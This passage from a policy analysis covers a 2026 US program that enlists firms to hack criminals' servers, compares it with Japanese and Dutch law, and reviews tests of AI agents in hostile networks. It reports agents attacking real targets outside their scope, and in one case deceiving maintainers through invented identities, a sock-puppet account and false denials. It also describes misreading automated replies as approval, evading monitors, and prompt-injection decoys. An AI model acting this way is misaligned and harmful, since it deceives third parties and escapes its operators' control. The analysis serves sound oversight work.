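In November the same coordination center opened a Threat Disruption Center, a separate project that is easy to mistake for the program's first operation. Companies there help to stop scams by pausing a victim's payment, taking down a malicious domain or banning a scammer's account, all under their own terms of service, as Help Net Security's *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (2026) explains. None of these actions involves breaking into a system. The government is paying TRM Labs about $95 million for technical support, including an AI platform for tracing stolen funds, according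 to Mint's *Trump Administration Unveils Project to Combat Cybercrime*.

The directors must send the White House their first report on the hacking program by February 8, 2027, 180 days after the memorandum. That report doesn't have to be public, and the memorandum doesn't require them to send it to Congress.

### Speed and scale against the companies' risk

The administration argues mainly that the government can't keep up alone. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* cites more than $20.8 billion in losses that American consumers reported for 2025. The administration blames outdated rules, poor coordination and a lack of consequences for the criminals, and it believes private companies have the speed and capacity to change this.

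CSIS largely agrees that some companies have the capacity to help. They own vast infrastructure and have intelligence capabilities comparable to a state's, and many of them want to do more. Their speed and scale could help against ransomware gangs, high-volume fraud and scam compounds in East Asia.

Operations that companies have carried out through the courts provide some evidence for this. Mondaq's *Private Sector Hackers* cites the 2020 action against TrickBot, in which US Cyber Command and a technology company with a court order eliminated 94% of the botnet's servers. It argues that courts probably lack the speed and technical expertise to approve enough such operations. But courts can be quick, as they were in Microsoft's case against Amadey and StealC. TrickBot also recovered well enough to reinstall Emotet a year later.

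The new program may also face delays. CSIS warns that working out a group's ties to a government could take months, by which time the chance to act may have gone. The presumption that groups are independent avoids some of this delay by letting the directors proceed when they don't know whether a group has such ties, but it also means sometimes hitting a government's own hackers.

Companies may not want the work. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, argues that executives at companies able to act at scale are unlikely to accept operations with ill-defined legal and operational risks. This is a serious problem for the administration's argument, because the companies with the most capacity also have the most customers, offices and employees to lose. Cooper and Chertoff expect the participants to be mainly defense and intelligence contractors and small specialist hacking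 firms. Those firms may be very good at hacking, but they don't run a large share of the internet.

Some of the risk is legal. The memorandum can't change the CFAA, and no court has decided whether the law's exception for government agencies covers a private company working for one. Cooper and Chertoff cite a recent Supreme Court decision, *Fluor v. Hencely*, under which contractors who are sued can't claim the government's immunity for conduct it didn't specifically order or authorize. A company would be in a fairly good position if it stayed within a precise written approval, but not if its agent entered the clinic's server. Mondaq's *License To Hack?* also warns that in a federal criminal trial, the duty to share evidence with the defense might reveal the company's tools and staff.

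Companies also face commercial and physical risks. Neil Shah, a Counterpoint Research analyst quoted in Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability*, notes that customers send security companies network data so that the companies can block attacks. Customers may share less if their data could be used in an offensive operation. CSIS reports that companies also fear for their staff, particularly if the targets include Mexican drug cartels, which the administration counts among transnational criminal organizations.

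CSIS wants the government to give companies a list of permitted targets, and Congress to grant participants blanket legal protection for the first year. The list would remove a good deal of uncertainty. Blanket protection is harder to accept, because it would leave strangers to bear the harm from mistakes when the companies had the least experience. CSIS also mentions starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. That seems wiser, since money taken by mistake is easier to return than a wiped server is to restore.

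### How Japan and the Netherlands decide

Japan also decided to let defenders enter attackers' servers, but it gave the job to public officials. Its parliament passed the Active Cyber Defense Law, a pair of acts, in May 2025, and the government planned to have the whole system working by 2027. Companies that run critical infrastructure must report intrusions, and the government may analyze certain internet traffic between Japan and other countries to look for attacks.

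Specially designated police officers may then access and neutralize a server used in an attack if leaving it alone would risk serious harm to people or property and the need is urgent. They may order the server's administrator to deal with the problem or do it themselves, for example by deleting the attacker's program. For the most serious attacks from abroad, those that are highly organized and aimed at important systems, the prime minister can order the armed forces to act with the police.

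An independent commission must normally approve the entry in advance. In an emergency, the officials may act first and notify the commission afterwards. If the server is abroad, the police must also consult the foreign minister before acting.

The Japanese rule depends mainly on the danger, and the American one mainly on who is behind the attack. If hackers were about to shut down a hospital, the Japanese police wouldn't first need to decide whether the hackers worked for a government. But the danger in the stolen files case might not be urgent enough to meet the Japanese rule, because the thief copied the data weeks ago and deleting one copy may prevent little further harm.

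Since 2019, Dutch law has allowed the police to secretly enter a suspect's computer when they investigate serious crimes, and in some cases to make data on it inaccessible. The prosecutor needs written authorization from an investigating judge. If the police know that the computer is in another country, they are supposed to ask that country for help. If they can't find out where it is, they may go ahead.

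| | US program of August 2026 | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters the system | Vetted companies supervised by the government | Police, sometimes with the armed forces | Police |
| Who approves it | Two department officials, plus a judge where the law requires one | Independent commission, except in emergencies | Investigating judge |
| Main condition | A foreign criminal group that isn't part of a government or wholly run by one | Urgent risk of serious harm | Suspicion of a serious crime |
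| If the server is abroad | Other US agencies check for conflicts | Police consult the foreign minister | Police ask the other country for help if they know the location |

In Japan and the Netherlands, an agency that wants to break into a foreign attacker's systems normally needs approval from someone outside the agency. In the American program, other agencies can object on behalf of their own operations, but the two departments that run the program make the final decision.

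### What approval at home can't settle abroad

American approval doesn't bind the country where the server is located. States disagree about whether entering a computer on another state's territory always breaks international law. Britain has argued that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids it, while France takes a stricter view. If an entry breaks the law, the state responsible needs a justification.

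A state might justify entry as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that it may take against a state that has wronged it, to make that state stop. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must normally demand that the wrong stop and announce its planned response, though it can skip some of this in urgent cases.

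Only states can take countermeasures, because the obligations at stake are ones states owe each other. A company whose files were stolen may have a claim against the thief, but it can't suspend the duties that the United States owes to the country hosting the server. The company can carry out a countermeasure on behalf of the United States, which would then be responsible for the company's actions much as if its own officials had taken them.

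Countermeasures fit the August program badly because they are a response to a state that has broken international law, and the program targets groups that are presumably not run by a state. To use this justification against an ordinary gang, the United States would have to show that the host country had itself broken international law, for instance by knowingly letting the gang operate. How far states have a duty to stop such gangs is disputed.

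A state may instead plead necessity, which doesn't require the host country to have done anything wrong. But the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Experts advising the Japanese government cited this justification before the 2025 law. Necessity might justify entering a system to stop an attack that is about to disable hospitals, but hardly to delete customer files that a thief took weeks ago.

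Even if the United States could justify the operation to another government, the people who carried it out might still face prosecution there. Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, and a foreign prosecutor doesn't have to accept approval from Washington as a defense. Government officials can sometimes claim immunity for official acts, but it is doubtful how far that protects secret hacking on another state's territory, and a contractor's claim would probably be weaker. The risk may be small for an engineer who stays in the United States, but it could be greater if she travels abroad, even for a holiday or a business trip.

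The United States itself prosecutes other countries' contractors. The program appears in a list of achievements that also includes charges against 12 Chinese contract hackers and law enforcement officers. The American case was that they had broken into American systems and that their government's approval was no defense.

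## Do today's AI agents stay on target inside a hostile network?

Officials can approve an operation against one server, but their approval means little if the AI agent carrying it out moves on to another. The main doubt is no longer whether agents are skilled enough. In late 2026, two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Whether agents will stay on target is harder to measure, and much of the evidence comes from security tests in which they attacked people or systems nobody had asked them to attack.

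### What happened at AISI in July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test comparing two of the institute's simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. Each agent had to break through the simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. In ten of the runs, agents also acted on the real internet, against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

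In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched the internet for words related to its task and found a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It apparently mistook the project for part of the exercise, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. The agent then tried to add malicious code to the project. This would have been a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they already trust.

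The project's maintainers had to approve the code first, so the agent tried to persuade them by sending emails from invented people and using a second account to vouch for the code. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and had the second account post a favorable review. Its reasoning shows that it planned to wait a few minutes before posting the review so that it would look independent.

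A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. It credits people's vigilance more than any technical barrier. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped the runs within an hour. Until then, AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

In a single run, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub credential that another lab's agent had left in public view, opened accounts with outside services and put attack code on a server reachable from the internet. OpenAI (2026) reports that the setup didn't work and that there is no evidence it affected anyone.

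### How much the test conditions explain

AISI had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain what they were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope.

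OpenAI treats the incident mainly as a problem with test environments. It stresses that the models ran with reduced safeguards and plans to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access and stopping rules. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets.

AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behavior, but doesn't think they fully explain it. In some runs the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI can't yet say how likely such behavior is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

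The unusual conditions are less reassuring for a defender who wants an agent to break into a thief's server, because that agent would also need network access and loosened classifiers, and the task might be too hard to complete within its limits. The defender could at least write clearer instructions and tell the agent which targets belong to innocent people.

Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person did not change how often it attacked. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) describes the follow-up in which AISI reported this in October. The researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. Sometimes it agreed that the attack was harmful and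 then carried it out. Other times it wrongly concluded that the target was simulated.

AISI describes the model's thinking as "motivated reasoning", which favors whatever conclusion lets the task go on. If the model had simply been confused, it should sometimes have made the opposite mistake and treated a simulated target as real, but AISI never saw this happen.

In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The replays don't measure how often Mythos 5 would get into that situation. But all four models faced a similar decision, so the large gap suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

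An agent can also mistake a third party's system for an authorized target and attack it. In a test by the security company Irregular, the target's invented name happened to match that of a real website. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. OpenAI reports that the model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Even a perfectly obedient agent could make this mistake, just as it could act on a wrong address in an approved operation.

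Anthropic found four incidents in tests built by a single outside partner, in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. The company then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious. This is useful evidence that such incidents are rare in Anthropic's records, although the review relied on Claude to recognize misbehavior by other versions of Claude.

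### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra published in September 2026 seem to contradict each other. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. On September 28, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

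OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety, explains both tests. OpenAI built its own test after agents it was evaluating in July broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent attacks a program to obtain a secret piece of text, and hid a second secret in a separate service that was easier to break into but wasn't an authorized target. The agent was supposed to leave that service alone, however often it failed at the real problem.

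AISI modeled its test on recent cases of agents attacking open-source projects. Other language models simulated the computers and the internet, so Astra couldn't reach any real systems. Astra's task was a security challenge that previous attempts had failed to solve, and internet access seemed to be available by accident.

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden shortcut | Break into a service next to the target | Attack an open-source project on the simulated internet |
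| GPT-5.6 Sol took it | 48% of cases | 6.3% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra took it | 0% of cases | 29.2% of runs |

Some of these figures vary between publications. The system card gives 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test when the model reasoned for as long as it could. It also reports that Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) in AISI's test. The card came out more than three weeks before AISI's announcement, so the number of runs or the counting method may have changed, but neither publication explains the difference. At either rate, Astra often attacked outsiders in AISI's simulation.

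Both results can be true because the tests gave different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI hadn't trained Astra on this trap, but had penalized it for cheating and taking unauthorized actions in other tasks. That may have taught Astra to leave a test's own infrastructure alone, but not strangers' software when it thought it had internet access.

Skill may partly explain why the two models' ranking reversed. To complete a supply-chain attack, an agent has to gain people's trust and get its code accepted, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed more often before finishing. But AISI found that Astra also engaged in attack activity more often in general, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation.

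When AISI said more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, the number of runs with out-of-scope behavior fell from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500. A clear written scope is therefore an easy and effective precaution with Astra. The two remaining runs are still a concern because the agent ignored a limit that AISI had stated.

OpenAI reports that Astra tried to ask for permission before attacking in 81% of the runs and went ahead after only automated messages in 27%. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment as approval. In some cases, its reasoning included a note that the reply was probably automated. An operator could easily recreate this problem by letting an agent ask questions at night, when nobody is there to answer, so the system should block the action until a person replies.

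Astra may also have attacked because it noticed that it was in a simulation. It often considered this possibility and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes to be simulated, AISI's result is much weaker evidence about real operations. But in earlier incidents, models wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

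The same doubt applies to good behavior. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage and found that it mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests weren't substantial evidence either way.

Astra also broke limits in some of OpenAI's other tests. In one, agents doing ordinary office work met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and found seriously unwanted actions by Astra in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's attempts to find credentials triggered more flags than its predecessor's. In one case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it found a service's secret key and used it to read messages without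 clear permission from the user.

That is close to what an agent might do on the thief's server if it found a saved login for another machine. OpenAI's results are good evidence that Astra stays within its limits more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the situations tested. But as OpenAI points out, the absence of attacks on two planted services doesn't prove that Astra would respect every boundary.

### How small error rates add up

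Suppose each run has a probability *p* of going out of scope, and one run doesn't affect another. The chance that at least one of *n* runs goes out of scope is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In AISI's July test, agents went out of scope in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 20 runs goes out of scope is about 82%.

This is only an illustration, because the 8.2% is an average over seven very different models. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. The rates were therefore 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5, 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. A real operation would have different instructions and safeguards, and it would have an opponent.

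The table applies the formula to several observed rates.

| Observed rate | Out of scope per run | At least one in 5 runs | At least one in 20 | At least one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra with the clearer scope (2 of 500) | 0.4% | 2% | 8% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in July (1 of 35) | 2.9% | 13% | 44% | 94% |
| All seven models in July (10 of 122) | 8.2% | 35% | 82% | Over 99% |
| Mythos 5 in July (9 of 43) | 20.9% | 69% | 99% | Over 99% |

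Even the lowest rate, 0.4%, would be a problem in a large operation. If the FBI had used a separate agent run for each of its roughly 4,258 PlugX removals, about 17 runs would have gone out of scope at that rate. The FBI avoided this risk by using a fixed delete command.

Very low failure rates are also hard to prove. An agency that wanted less than a 5% chance of any out-of-scope run in 1,000 would need a rate of about one in 20,000. Establishing that with 95% confidence by testing alone would take around 58,000 independent runs without a failure. OpenAI's replay of coding tasks was nearly that large, but Astra had 34 serious flags, or about one in 1,600.

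Going out of scope doesn't always cause harm. AISI found no real-world harm from its 19 cases, and a connection to the wrong machine may only add a line to a log.

### When the adversary writes what the agent reads

None of the people AISI's agents contacted in July had prepared for an AI intruder. A criminal who expects one can plant text anywhere on his own server, including in file names, logs and the messages the server sends to visitors. A language model receives both this material and its operator's instructions as text, so it may mistake a sentence in a log for an order. Researchers call this attack prompt injection.

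*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, a 2024 paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, proposed using prompt injection to stop AI attackers. Its system, Mantis, sets up decoy services that look easy to break into. When an attacking agent tries to break into one, Mantis hides instructions in the service's replies that can waste the agent's time or even make it attack its own operator's machine. The paper reported that Mantis was more than 95% effective in its experiments.

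Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2024), in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, also exploited models' trust in what they read, their limited memory and their tendency to persist with one approach. These methods succeeded up to 90% of the time.

Both teams wanted to protect ordinary networks from criminals, but a criminal could protect his own server in the same way. If a company sends an agent to delete its stolen files from that server, the agent is the intruder and reads the same kinds of replies. It may be in a worse position than a criminal's agent, because it has to avoid harming anyone else. The thief could embarrass the company, and perhaps end the operation, just by misleading the agent into attacking a hospital.

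These experiments used much older models, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist planted instructions. In OpenAI's internal test of instructions hidden in outside material, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that were writing code, using tools or operating a computer. With 15 attempts at a scenario, an attacker had an estimated 27.0% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-5.6 Sol and an 8.5% chance against Astra.

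This is a large improvement, but an attacker on his own server can make many attempts. If Astra failed against 0.21% of planted texts and each was an independent attempt, 300 texts would have about a 47% chance of fooling it at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that ignores one version of a trick will probably ignore a similar one. The attacker could also practice against any model he can access and keep only the texts that work, though this would be harder if the defender used a restricted model.

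OpenAI also tested whether agents would follow messages from other agents. It gave each model a browsing task in a simulated environment with a message board, where planted posts urged the model to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% but never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behavior, so the rates don't describe normal use. Astra's result is still encouraging, because a criminal might plant similar requests for a visiting agent.

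In AISI's July incident, this happened outside a simulation. Mythos 5 planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and carry them out. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, explaining how to reuse its accounts, and AISI found that later agents did so. Nobody had set a trap for these agents, but their behavior shows that some agents will use whatever they find, which a criminal could exploit by planting a misleading credential.

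Some decoys need no instructions. The thief could save a login named "backup" on his server that leads to a clinic he has also broken into. An agent looking for other copies of the stolen files would have a good reason to use it. Astra's refusal to attack the planted service in OpenAI's test is only partly reassuring, because that service wasn't what the agent had come to attack, while the thief can make his decoy look like what the agent was sent to find.

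The criminal could also make the server look like a test, with invented company names and convenient clues. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated even when nobody was encouraging it to. No published test shows whether a criminal could exploit this, but it would be worth testing before anyone sends an agent into a real criminal's network.

A defender can keep some decisions away from the model. AISI is adding finer network controls to its simulations, and monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. In a real operation, a filter that allowed only approved addresses would stop the agent from using the login for the clinic, however convincing it looked. The agent could still report the login, and a person could investigate who owned the machine.

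Monitoring the agent's written reasoning might also reveal that someone had misled it. However, OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehavior in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to. A deceived agent may not be hiding anything, but its reasoning could still look sensible because it would be based on false evidence.

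An address filter wouldn't help if the thief put the company's name on another victim's records, because the agent could delete them without connecting to a forbidden address. The company could guard against this by giving the agent digital fingerprints of its stolen files and letting it delete only exact copies. If the thief edited or encrypted a file, its fingerprint would no longer match, and the agent would have to leave it alone or ask someone to decide.

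## Does this job need more trust than other defensive work?

How much trust a defensive job needs depends on how much damage the agent could do and how likely somebody is to stop it in time. An agent that breaks into a thief's server may be tricked into deleting a clinic's records, but one that only installs software updates could crash the computers of a thousand clinics.

### What makes a job need trust

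*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how people and AI systems should delegate tasks, argues that a job whose result is hard to check needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. If checking is easy, as with a mathematical proof, it hardly matters who did the work. The paper also recommends stricter safeguards for irreversible acts, such as deleting a database, than for reversible ones, such as drafting an email.

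A rough formula combines these points. Suppose an agent tries something harmful with probability *m*, checks stop a share *c* of such attempts, and an attempt that gets through does damage *D*. The expected damage is then *m*(1 − *c*)*D*. Someone who will accept an expected damage of at most *R* needs an agent for which

*m* < *R* / ((1 − *c*)*D*).

The smaller *m* has to be, the more trust the job needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad update could do 1,000 units of damage and checks stop 99.9% of harmful attempts, while a break-in could do 50 units and checks stop half. Then (1 − *c*)*D* is 1 for updates and 25 for the break-in, so the agent that breaks in has to be 25 times less likely to try something harmful. If the checks on updates stop only 90% of attempts, (1 − *c*)*D* for updates rises to 100, and updates need four times as much trust as the break-in. The two jobs need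 equal trust when the checks on updates stop 97.5%.

### Eight jobs compared

The table compares eight defensive jobs. The second column shows how much attack skill the developer has to let the model use for each job instead of blocking it with refusals.

All of these ratings are inferences, not findings from a study. The ratings for attack skill and consent follow fairly directly from how people do these jobs today. The ratings for undoing and checking the work apply to an owner who takes ordinary precautions. The last column is the most speculative because it describes what a capable agent with aims of its own could do.

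| Job | Attack skill needed | Consent of those affected | Can someone undo it? | Can someone check it beforehand? | Worst outcome if the AI had other aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and fix flaws in the owner's software | High for finding, low for fixing | Yes | Mostly | Fixes yes, unreported flaws no | It conceals serious flaws or adds new ones |
| Watch the owner's network | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people decide how to respond | It hides a break-in |
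| Isolate the owner's machines | Low | Yes | Usually, by reconnecting them | Only if there is time | It shuts down a hospital or factory |
| Distribute patches | None | Yes, in general terms | Often, but sometimes only by hand | Yes, through tests and gradual release | It takes control of millions of machines |
| Run decoys | Low | Yes, except for the intruder | Yes | Yes | It warns intruders |
| Sinkhole a botnet | None | From a registry or court, not from the machines' owners | Mostly | Yes, by checking the domains | It takes over the botnet if the malware accepts its commands |
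| Clean third-party machines | Some to high | Usually not | Partly | Yes for a fixed command, poorly for an agent that improvises | It keeps access to thousands of strangers' machines |
| Enter attackers' servers | High | No | Often not | Poorly | It builds up secret access, attacks others or provokes a government |

An action that is easy to undo can still do lasting harm. An agent that disconnects a hospital's computers can reconnect them in seconds, but by then a patient may have missed treatment.

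Entering attackers' servers has the worst rating, or ties for it, in every column except the last. Distributing patches is worse there because it reaches so many machines that it could do more damage. The case that entering servers needs the most trust therefore depends on how hard that work is to supervise.

### Why a break-in is hard to supervise

The White House memorandum behind the August 2026 program defines a surveillance operation partly by the "intent to remain undetected". The agent has to hide from the thief and often from the hosting firm, which might warn its customer. But the server's owner is the person most likely to notice if the agent does something it shouldn't, and an owner who doesn't know the agent is there can't refuse what it does. In AISI's July incident, by contrast, a maintainer of the targeted software project saw the malicious code and refused it.

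Secrecy also makes it harder for the agent's own operators to supervise it. The thief may notice the traffic if the agent reports every few seconds, but if it works silently for a day, its operators can't see what it is doing or stop it. They could disguise the reports as ordinary web traffic, but an agent that is good at hiding messages from the thief might be able to hide some from its operators too.

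The lack of consent makes it harder to check the work afterwards. A company knows which machines belong on its own network, keeps backups, and can ask the accounting department about a missing file. It has no such records for the thief's server. If the agent reports that it deleted 400 stolen files and nothing else, most of the evidence comes from the agent or from a machine it controlled.

The agent also has to do things that a public model would refuse. Refusals are a crude safeguard, but they can work even when the person giving the order is dishonest or has the wrong address. They also get in the way of milder defensive work. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by a technology company, reports that some attackers now put text in their malware to make AI models refuse to analyze it. A model allowed to read malware can still refuse to attack anybody, whereas one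 allowed to break into servers may attack any that its operators appear to have approved as a target.

In this work, a good operation is hard to tell from a bad one. Suppose monitoring software records an agent copying a password, logging in to a second machine and erasing the traces of its visit. That would be an emergency on the company's own network, but it might be part of the plan in an approved operation. Telling the difference requires knowing who owns the second machine and why the agent went there, and the agent's own account may be the only source for both.

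An agent can also interpret its orders too broadly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) imagines an artificial general intelligence in charge of cyber defense that launches preemptive attacks on any system it considers potentially hostile. The danger depends a great deal on the job. An overzealous agent that can only block traffic on its owner's network will turn away too many visitors, while one that can break into servers may attack some it should have left alone.

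### Updates reach far more machines

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand. Customers had installed the software themselves and given it deep access to Windows, so CrowdStrike hadn't needed to break into any of the computers.

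That was an accident, but others have used updates to attack people deliberately. In 2020, Russian hackers hid a backdoor in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. An AI in charge of such updates could do the same without knowing how to break into anything.

The best reply is that updates are easier to check than hack-backs. Customers generally get the same file, so one good test can protect millions of machines. The company can also send the update to 1% of customers first and wait a day. If CrowdStrike had done so, about 85,000 computers might have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Independent researchers can examine the file as well. In a hack-back, nobody has a copy of the thief's server to practice on, and outsiders usually don't know the operation is happening.

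However, these checks work only if the company runs them and they catch the problem. A bug in CrowdStrike's program for checking such files let the faulty one through, and the company didn't release that kind of update in stages. The SolarWinds update carried the company's genuine digital signature, and the hidden code went unnoticed for months.

In the invented example, the break-in needs more trust than the update work only if checks on updates stop more than 97.5% of harmful attempts. Ordinary testing and gradual release may reach that rate for errors that crash computers immediately, but probably not for hidden code written by a skilled AI. An AI that writes, approves and ships updates on its own could therefore need more trust than one that breaks into a single criminal's server. The break-in needs more trust only if someone else controls the release of updates.

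### A bug hunter knows secrets

An AI that looks for flaws may find zero-days, as GPT-6 Astra did in Irregular's tests, and could use them before vendors fix them. It also needs much of an attacker's skill, because the clearest way to show that a flaw is dangerous is to exploit it.

But it doesn't need access to other people's machines. A company can give the model a copy of the source code on an offline computer and have people read its report before passing anything on. The model's knowledge of a flaw also loses most of its value once customers install the fix. An agent that breaks into servers needs both knowledge of flaws and a network connection.

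This is a good reply, but people can test only the flaws that the model reports, not the ones it leaves out. If it finds 100 flaws and reports 95, the report won't reveal the other five. The company could have another developer's model search the same code. The company should be suspicious if the first model reported most of the minor flaws that the second one found but few of the serious ones. This won't help if both models leave out the same flaws.

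Bug hunting therefore needs more trust than its defensive purpose suggests. It needs less trust than a break-in as long as the model stays offline, but the difference shrinks if the company lets the model test exploits over the internet.

### Splitting the job

A defender can divide an operation instead of giving all of it to one agent. An AI could trace the thief's server, check its address, analyze his malware and draft a proposal. Officials would decide whether to go ahead, and a person or a fixed program would then enter the server. The August 2026 program already separates proposing an operation from approving it, but the memorandum doesn't stop a company from using the same AI agent to draft the proposal and carry out the break-in.

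*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to split the work. The paper considers a person who can hand decisions to an AI whose values may differ from their own. It proves that if the values differ, the person should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if the AI is almost perfectly aligned. For a particular decision, the person can weigh the AI's greater ability against the difference in values. Many people make this trade-off with financial advisers, who charge fees their clients would rather not pay.

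The proof applies to idealized agents that reason perfectly about probabilities, which real models don't, but its distinction is useful here. Checking whether 9,875 addresses still belong to the same customers is a well-defined task, while "Get the files back from this server" could involve almost any decision, including whether to use a clinic's password.

Even when the job is split, people still depend on the AI's evidence, just as the judge in the No-IP case depended on Microsoft's. An AI with other aims could get an innocent company's server approved as a target by leaving out a few facts. Officials could have a second model argue against each proposal and, if it wouldn't warn the thief, have a person call the hosting firm.

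The work inside the server is harder to split. Suppose the agent needs 300 commands and a person takes 30 seconds to approve each one. That adds two and a half hours, and the person will probably stop reading carefully long before the end. Operators could instead require approval only before the agent enters another machine, changes a setting or deletes something. Deleting known files from one server might then take only a handful of approvals. But an agent that watches a criminal from inside his systems for weeks will keep running into situations nobody planned for, and each time it will have to either wait for someone or decide for itself.

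Splitting an operation is usually a good solution, but it works by giving the AI a different job, so it doesn't show that an agent could do the whole break-in with less trust.

### What it costs to say no

If defenders don't let AI agents break into servers, some criminals will go undisturbed. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the longer banks, hospitals and utilities wait for the most powerful security tools, the longer they remain vulnerable while attackers carry on. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China either already has models with comparable cyber capabilities or will have them in just under a year.

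These are good reasons to help defenders find and repair their own flaws quickly, but much weaker reasons to let an AI break into other people's systems. If AI-led break-ins were ruled out, defenders could still use sinkholes, court orders and warnings to victims, and people could still carry out approved break-ins that an AI helped prepare. Ruling them out would therefore allow only the harm that nothing but an AI-led break-in could have prevented.

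Refusing to use an agent would probably do little harm in the case of the stolen customer files, because the thief may have other copies. It could do much more if a ransomware gang was about to erase the decryption keys for 50 hospitals from its server. A trained team with a fast approval procedure might retrieve the keys in time, but if it couldn't, the refusal would do real harm.

Agents might also make it less work to disrupt the same criminals repeatedly. LummaC2's operators replaced their seized domains by the next day, but if defenders could take down the new ones every day, the customers might eventually leave. Nobody has shown that this would work. Much of it wouldn't require a break-in, because agents could prepare the court papers and the requests to hosting firms.

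Criminals can use AI to rebuild faster too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four ways AI may affect cyber conflict and finds no single answer to whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

### Which jobs researchers would give to AI

In May 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, released a report on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", AI systems that could run cyber operations at the level of sophisticated criminal groups or possibly intelligence agencies. According to an IAPS researcher's summary in Just Security, the report warns that operators could lose control of such an agent if it is misaligned, if an adversary exploits it, or if several agents interact in harmful ways.

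The same article proposes eight guardrails in case companies use AI in the August 2026 program:

1. Test each system beforehand in realistic and highly secure simulated networks.
2. Have senior officials certify that the system is fit for the work and political leaders that it is appropriate, and tell Congress about each decision.
3. Monitor the system in real time.
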